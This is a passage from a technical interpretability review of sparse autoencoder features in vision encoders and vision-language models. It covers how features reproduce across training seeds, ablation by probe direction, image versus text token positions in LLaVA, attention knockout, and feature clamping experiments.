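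The experiment had three settings, each with one layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP's image encoder and five dictionaries that differed only in their seed. Li sampled 128 features from each dictionary and paired each with its match in the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs per setting. The matching is one to one and makes the directions of matched features as similar as possible overall. For each pair, Li removed the feature by subtraction and recorded the change in the encoder's output, $\delta$. After doing the same with the match, which gives $\delta'$, Li computed the output error over a set of images:

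$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

A pair passes the output test if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If the second change has the same direction as the first but half the size, the error is exactly 0.25, so the pair just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Features per dictionary | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Share | Sampled features that pass in all four other dictionaries, of 640 |
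| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 | 12% | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 | 41% | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 | 70% | 368 |

The counts hardly changed on 500 new images. Relaxing the bound from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the lowest share only to 16%, and tightening it to 0.1 lowered the highest only to 61%. No pair passed in two controls, one that replaced the second dictionary with one whose directions stayed random and one that shuffled the matches among the sampled features. One pair passed in a third control, which used dictionaries trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones.

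Similar directions don't guarantee similar ablations, because a feature's effect also depends on when it is active and how strongly. Li demonstrated this by copying each dictionary, keeping every direction, and exchanging the encoder rows and biases between features. Each feature then had a counterpart with exactly the same direction but different activity, and none of the 640 pairs passed. At the edited layer, the mismatch between two features' contributions is

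$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their lists of coefficients across all patches, and $r$ the ratio of the lengths of those lists. Two features with the same direction and overall strength ($c = r = 1$) but $\rho = 0.8$ have a mismatch of 0.4, which is above the bound of 0.25.

This formula doesn't require running the later layers, and it takes about a hundredth of a second per pair at DINOv2's layer 6, compared with about a second for the output test. It mispredicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One of these errors persisted on a third set of images. The two features in that pair had a mismatch of 0.178 at the edited layer, but the later layers turned it into an output error of 0.451.

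Splitting doesn't explain most of the failures. Li also replaced the match with up to eight features from the other dictionary, and then with a weighted sum of all its features. Where the original match was weak, the weighted sum made at most 11 more pairs pass per setting, out of 544 to 2,048. A smaller dictionary may be more reproducible. At DINOv2's layer 11, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 features and 70% with half as many, although Li had designed the test using the larger dictionaries.

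The experiment covered only vision encoders and did not use modality labels. It also removed one feature at a time, while the modality test removes groups, which could be more stable than their members. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the most active features of SigLIP dictionaries recur across seeds, and Li cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that subspaces reproduce where single features don't. We don't yet know whether the group of image-dominant features reproduces in this sense, and a verdict from one dictionary depends on it.

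### Checks with and without the dictionary

Training dictionaries with several seeds and repeating the whole test on each, including the labelling, directly measures how much the result depends on the training run. Each dictionary gives its own difference between the loss from ablating image-dominant features and the loss from ablating text-dominant ones. If the sign of that difference changes from seed to seed, the test is inconclusive. Resampling the photographs can't replace repeating the test with new seeds, because it leaves the dictionary fixed.

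Ablating features in groups helps with splitting if the researcher chooses them by what they do. Chanin and colleagues' method, which adds features to a probe until F1 stops rising, finds the parts of a split concept. It is less suited to absorption, because there are many absorbing features, each active on few inputs and pointing only slightly along the concept's direction. To find them, one can take the photographs of women on which all the chosen features are off, check that a probe on the original embedding still detects a woman, and look for the features that contribute to the probe's score there. Training with a Matryoshka autoencoder makes absorption less frequent but doesn't remove its soft form.

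The strongest check leaves out the dictionary. One trains a linear classifier on the original embeddings to distinguish women from men, scales its weights to a vector $w$ of length 1, and removes that direction:

$$x' = x - (w\cdot x - m)\,w$$

Here $m$ is the average of $w\cdot x$ over the photographs, so the edit removes the differences between photographs along $w$ and keeps the average. The edit doesn't use a learned dictionary, so splitting, absorption and reconstruction error don't affect it. In the bride example, removing the "woman" direction erases the difference along that direction between the bride and the other people in the photographs. If zeroing a group of features does much less damage than removing the direction, part of the concept is probably outside the group.

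The same method can address the modality question. Let $v$ be the direction from a classifier trained only on captions. Removing $v$ from the photographs changes the photograph classifier's score by $-(v\cdot x - m_v)(w\cdot v)$, where $m_v$ is the average of $v\cdot x$. If $w$ and $v$ are at right angles, the score doesn't change, so photographs and captions encode gender along unrelated directions. If they point almost the same way, removing the caption direction damages the photograph classifier nearly as much as removing the classifier's own direction, so the concept lies along a shared direction even if the dictionary has only image-dominant and text-dominant features for it.

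There is some evidence that probe directions detect concepts better than sparse features do. In Chanin and colleagues' letter task, no sparse feature in any of the Gemma dictionaries matched the probe's F1. But a probe needs labels, and it uses any cue that correlates with them, so a direction trained on the fashion classifier's labels could be largely a direction for clothes. One direction may also not be enough. After removing it, one should train a new classifier on what remains, and if that classifier still recognises women, remove its direction too and repeat until accuracy reaches chance. The number of directions removed measures how widely the embedding spreads the concept, which the drop in accuracy from zeroing a single group of features can't measure.

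## Image tokens and text tokens in models that generate text

CLIP represents a photograph as one vector, so removing a feature takes a single edit. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens for the same photograph, the question's tokens follow them, and each token has a separate vector at every layer. Zeroing the "woman" feature in such a model requires choosing token positions and a layer, and two reasonable choices can give opposite results.

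### Layer and position

Let $h_p^{\ell}$ be the vector at position $p$ after layer $\ell$, and $z_{p,j}^{\ell}$ the coefficient of feature $j$ there. Zeroing a group of features $S$ at a set of positions $P$ gives

$$\tilde{h}_p^{\ell} = h_p^{\ell} - \sum_{j\in S} z_{p,j}^{\ell}\,d_j \ \text{ if } p\in P, \qquad \tilde{h}_p^{\ell} = h_p^{\ell} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

and the remaining layers run on the result. In CLIP the experimenter chooses only $S$. Here the same image-dominant features can come out of the image positions, the question's positions or both.

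Positions exchange information only through attention. At each position, an attention head adds a weighted mixture of the contents of all earlier positions to that position's vector. This copies information without changing the vectors at the earlier positions. LLaVA puts the image before the question, so information can pass from the image tokens to the question tokens but not the other way (*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, 2024).

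A made-up two-layer model shows the consequence. It has an image token, a question token and a last position, where the answer comes out. A number at each position gives the strength of "woman". This number starts at 1 for the image token and 0 for the other two. In layer 1, the question token adds the image token's number to its own. In layer 2, the last position adds the question token's number to its own. The model answers "a woman" if the last position's number ends above 0.5.

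| Edit | Question token after layer 1 | Last position after layer 2 | Answers "a woman"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Zero the image token before layer 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Zero the image token after layer 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Zero the question token before layer 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Zero the question token after layer 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

Zeroing the image token before layer 1 destroys the concept "woman", but zeroing it after layer 1 has no effect because the question token already holds a copy. Zeroing the question token has no effect before layer 1 and destroys the concept after it. A researcher who ablates only before layer 1 would therefore conclude that the model encodes "woman" visually, while one who ablates only after layer 1 would conclude that it encodes "woman" textually.

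The feature's label also changes. Before layer 1, "woman" is active only at the image token, so its modality score is 1. After layer 1, it is equally active at both tokens and its score is 0.5, although layer 1 only copied it to the text token.

Real models may have more than one route from the image token to the last position. If the last position also adds 0.6 times the image token's number in layer 2, it ends at 1.6. Zeroing the image token after layer 1 leaves 1.0, and zeroing the question token leaves 0.6. Both values are above the threshold, so the answer changes only when both tokens are zeroed.

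### Removing an object's image tokens

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, removed whole image tokens instead of features. They took COCO photographs with fewer than four labelled objects, one of which covered about 2 to 4% of the picture. They then replaced the image tokens at that object's location, before the first layer of LLaVA 1.5's language model, and measured the damage in three ways:

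- They asked for a description and checked whether the object's name disappeared from it.
- They asked "Is there a [object] in this image?" and checked whether "Yes" turned into "No".
- For 100 hand-picked images they asked an open question such as "What is on the bed?", started the answer with "It is a", and checked whether the next word changed.

The experiment compared the object's tokens with three baselines. The first was random tokens, and the second was tokens with unusually large vectors, which some researchers think hold information about the whole image. The third and strongest was the tokens that mattered most to the answer "Yes" according to integrated gradients, which scores each input by summing the output's sensitivity to it over many small steps. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications that became wrong.

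| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| The object's and adjacent ones | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| The same with a second ring of neighbours | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Highest gradient scores | 60 | 59 | 49 | 71 |
| Random | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
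| Random | 250 | 24 | 0 | 17 |
| Unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Removing the object's tokens and their neighbours impaired the model more than removing a slightly larger number of tokens with high gradient scores. The neighbours matter because CLIP's image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so a token next to a dog can contain some information about the dog.

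The percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions are less precise than they look. Neo and colleagues report 4,318 images, but in these two columns every percentage in the object, gradient and large-vector rows is a multiple of 1/39 (71.79% is 28 out of 39). The percentages in the random rows are consistent with multiples of 1/41. If those were the sample sizes, the gap between 72% and 49% is nine images. The open-question figures are consistent with a sample of 90, where the same comparison is 78 against 45. For LLaVA-Phi, a second model, the yes/no figures are consistent with 488 cases, with losses of 86% for the object and its neighbours and 27% for the gradient baseline. The ranking is therefore solid, but the percentages in the first two columns could easily be off by several points.

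Neo and colleagues' choice of images also raises the losses. LLaVA sometimes names an object from its surroundings after the object is gone. For example, it might name a keyboard because there is a monitor behind it. The researchers therefore made a second copy of each photograph with noise over the object, and kept only the images where the model named the object in the original but not in the copy. The losses would be smaller on unfiltered photographs, and an unchanged answer could mean either that the concept is in other image tokens or that the model guessed it from the scene.

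### Why they used the mean

Neo and colleagues replaced each token with the average image token over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They avoided zero because image tokens usually have much larger norms than text tokens, and the average keeps the replacement in the normal range. Unlike a sparse feature, a whole token has no off state.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the norm of image tokens matters. Shrinking all the image tokens to a hundredth of their length before the first layer made the model understand images worse, even though it didn't change their directions, which are usually thought to carry the content. The paper's explanation is that each layer adds an update to the existing vector, and an update of ordinary size hardly changes a very long vector, so image tokens pass through the early layers almost unchanged. Zeroing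 a token removes this protection along with the content.

They also found that random tokens are a weak baseline, because about 40% of the image tokens in the models they studied carry nothing specific to the image. Some of these are nearly identical for every photograph and receive a lot of attention. The others, about 30% of all tokens, receive very little and hardly change from layer to layer. Removing this second kind from LLaVA-1.5 raised its average score over several benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of the remaining tokens lowered it to 50.1. About 16 of 40 randomly chosen tokens would be ones the model does not need, so a fairer control for an object's tokens is the same number of informative tokens from elsewhere in the picture.

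### When the image's information reaches the text

Researchers trace copying with attention knockout, which cuts the connection between a source and a target position without deleting the source's vector. They set the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. The target's other weights grow because they must add up to 1.

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked attention over different layers of four LLaVA models and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. They used six kinds of question about photographs, with about 920 examples of each kind, all of which the models had answered correctly. General information about the whole picture moved into the question's tokens in the lower layers. Information about the objects relevant to the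 question followed in the middle layers, and the combined result moved from the question to the last position in the higher layers.

*What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked the generated tokens from attending to the image at any layer. The model still named the main objects and some spatial relations, so the instruction tokens must have held a summary of the image. Blocking the instruction tokens from attending to the image instead reduced the F1 score of the model's descriptions to zero.

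Neo and colleagues found a more direct route for small objects. Blocking attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last position in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance on the open questions to 82% of its normal level. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect, and blocking it in all layers reduced performance to 67%. The information behind the remaining performance presumably travelled through the question's tokens, as in the toy model with two routes.

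In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) ran the closest real counterpart to the toy ablation. They set the vectors at all image positions of LLaVA-NeXT 7B to zero after one layer at a time. The damage was catastrophic in the early layers, shrank steeply about halfway through the model, and was negligible after layer 12. They conclude that the image information has moved into the text tokens by then.

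However, their score measured how coherent the model's description was, and the human graders who checked the score compared the grammar of the outputs, so a fluent description of the wrong picture could score well. The early damage may also partly reflect how abnormal a zero vector is at a position that normally holds a large one. The result also seems to conflict with Neo and colleagues' finding that the last position still draws information about objects from image tokens in layers 15 to 24. Both can be true if the text tokens hold the gist of the picture by layer 12 while details of small objects stay at image positions for longer.

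Studies disagree about whether useful information moves between image and text tokens in the earliest layers. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports no meaningful flow there, which conflicts with the first stage described by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues. It decodes the vector at the last position into words and finds that they track the type of question. For a question beginning "How many cars", the word at layer 10 was "number". Fan and colleagues, a team that overlaps with VisiPruner's, let image tokens enter LLaVA-1.5 only at a later layer. Entering at layer 5 gave an average score of 53.3, slightly above the normal 52.7, and entering at layer 10 gave 51.3. Because they trained the model for each setting, the experiment shows that a model can do without the first few layers of image processing, but the original model may still use them.

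An ablation at image positions therefore has no single correct layer. It needs to be run at several layers to show where the loss from ablating at image positions falls and where the loss from ablating at text positions rises.

### One feature, two kinds of position

Features that a sparse autoencoder learns from a language model's text activations can also be active on image tokens. In a post they describe as work in progress, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders from the text model Gemma-2B to a LLaVA model built from it. They gave the LLaVA model small photographs from 100 categories and looked up what each active feature responds to in text.

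| Photographs of | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphins | recipes and server deployment (30 of 100 images) | underwater animals and marine research (88) | oceanic fauna (77) |
| Skyscrapers | property listings (11) | physical structures or buildings (68) | buildings and structures (87) |
| Boys | sports teams (17) | traditional clothing (87) | clothing products (89) |

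These are the most widely shared features in each case, after the researchers removed those that were active on too many images. At layer 0 the features have little to do with the pictures, but by layer 10 they usually match them. For the photographs of boys, the top features at both later layers concern clothes, the same cue that makes the CLIP gender results hard to interpret. For clouds, the second most common feature at layer 12 was for cloud computing, and it was active on 89 of 100 photographs. It would count as cross-modal by the activity criterion, even though clouds and cloud computing are connected only through the word.

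This pattern, in which text dictionaries reconstruct image tokens poorly in early layers and better in later ones, agrees with a finding that *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls delayed alignment. The paper tested whether this always happens and concluded that it depends on the language model. In models where it does, the dictionary fits worst in exactly the layers where zeroing features at image positions has an effect.

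The mismatch may arise because image tokens have been processed more than text tokens when they enter the language model. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), the nearest neighbours of an image token at layer 0 were already patches with related content, because the vision encoder had processed the image. The neighbours of a text token were variants of the same word rather than synonyms, since text tokens acquire their meaning gradually. So a dictionary trained on both at an early layer may learn separate image and text features for "dog" simply because the word "dog" has not been processed yet.

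A feature can also be active at image positions without the model using it there. Rajaram and colleagues took the difference between the average image tokens of two ImageNet classes and added it to every image token, which changed what the model described. Adding the direction for "pizza" made the model describe a picture of hay bales on a farm as a picnic. Directions built from words, using either the vectors the model uses to score output words or its internal vectors for the class names, did no better than random ones. The direction for a concept in words was evidently not the one the model relied on at image positions, even though their dictionaries shared more features between the modalities in deeper layers.

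A modality score is harder to measure in models that generate text than in CLIP, where each input has one vector. For example, a feature might have coefficient 1 on 30 of 576 image tokens and on one of ten question tokens.

| How to combine tokens | Image | Text | Modality score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over tokens | 0.052 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Sum over tokens | 30 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Highest value | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

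The same activity makes the feature count as leaning towards text, almost entirely visual, or fully shared. The difference in norms also distorts the score. If longer image vectors give a feature a coefficient of 20 on image tokens and 2 on text tokens, and it is active equally often on both, it scores 0.91, or 0.99 if the coefficients are squared. Scaling every vector to the same length before training the autoencoder would remove this effect. Lanza and colleagues average over tokens when they choose the inputs that best represent a feature.

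### Clamping and injecting features

Most sparse-feature experiments on generative models set a feature to a high value and look at what the model writes. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (ICCV 2025), Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 131,072 features, 256 of them active, on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. When they clamped a feature for joy and celebration (set it to a fixed value) at 50 on all tokens, the model answered "happiness" when asked how it felt about a cheerful picture. Without clamping, it replied that it was an AI and had no feelings.

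These are case studies. In their one attempt to count, the researchers clamped 100 object features, one at a time, while the model described a plain white image, and only 11 changed the output. The edit applies to image and text positions together, so it cannot separate their effects. A feature that puts joy into a story about a white square may act only at the positions where the model generates text.

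The same paper comes closest to a position-specific version of the test. To explain why the model answered "yes" instead of "no", the method sets one feature to zero at one token and measures the change in $d$, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". With 256 active features on each of 576 image tokens, that would take 147,456 separate runs for one picture. They used a linear approximation instead, which for a single feature amounts to

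$$\Delta d \approx -z_{p,j}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial z_{p,j}}$$

and needs only one pass forward and one backward through the model.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues applied this approximate method to a question about whether a map shows Bolivia covering part of the Amazon Basin. Bolivia is not on the map, but LLaVA answered yes. At image positions, the features that contributed most were active on the legend and the country names. At text positions, the word "Bolivia" contributed most. They conclude that the model used the right parts of the map but was misled by the question's words and its own background knowledge. This is one example, and the features were sorted by position, not by whether they are image-dominant or text-dominant. The approximation can also fail for large changes.

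Their procedure also sets the feature's value before TopK, which exposes it to the refill problem described earlier.

To correct the answer, they clamped a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs to a high value. The model stopped claiming that the map showed Bolivia in the basin, but instead of giving the correct answer, it said that the map lacked the information. A street-sign feature has no obvious connection to Bolivia. As with the large negative values in the unlearning experiments, setting a feature to an extreme enough value can change an answer without showing where the model had stored it.

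Lanza and colleagues counted 132 multimodal features, 2,291 textual ones and 470 visual ones. When a feature had descriptions for both modalities that did not match well enough, they assigned it to the modality its description fitted better, so the visual and textual groups include some features that respond to both. They then picked one feature of each kind, set its activation to 60, nearly 20 times the average, and asked the model for a story about a person, once with a picture and once without.

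The multimodal feature seemed to change the story most, and all three features had more effect when there was a picture. The comparison is qualitative and uses one feature per group, so it can't show whether the differences come from the modalities or from the three particular concepts. Lanza and colleagues write that their findings do not establish a causal relationship.

Olson and colleagues also compared the patches where features were active at the projector's output with those at layer 6 of the language model, though only qualitatively. The same core patches were active at layer 6, along with additional ones, which fits the evidence that image positions keep their content through the early layers.

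### Separating positions from features

No published study appears to have zeroed a labelled group of sparse features at image positions, then at text positions, and compared the losses. Rajaram and colleagues laid the groundwork by training dictionaries on a mixture of image and text tokens from five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, with 32,000 features and only about five active on average. They also found an obstacle. Replacing the vectors at image positions with their reconstructions lowered accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks only slightly, but replacing them at every position brought accuracy close to chance. They suspect this is because they trained the dictionaries on captions with simple instructions, whereas the benchmarks use more complex multiple-choice questions.

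Replacing the vectors at text positions with a decoding of the remaining features would break the model through reconstruction error alone. Subtracting the ablated features' contributions from the original vectors avoids this. The dictionary would probably still miss more of the information at text positions than at image positions, so the two would not be equally comparable.

The wording of the question also affects the test. "Is there a woman in the picture?" puts the concept into the text whatever the image shows. Zeroing the "woman" feature at the question's positions would then remove what the model was asked to look for, so a wrong answer would not be evidence of how the model encodes the photograph. "Who is waiting for the bus?" doesn't name the concept, so any trace of "woman" at its tokens must have come from the image or from the model's expectations about who waits for buses. Asking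 the same question about a matched photograph of a man separates these two sources, because the expectations are the same for both pictures.
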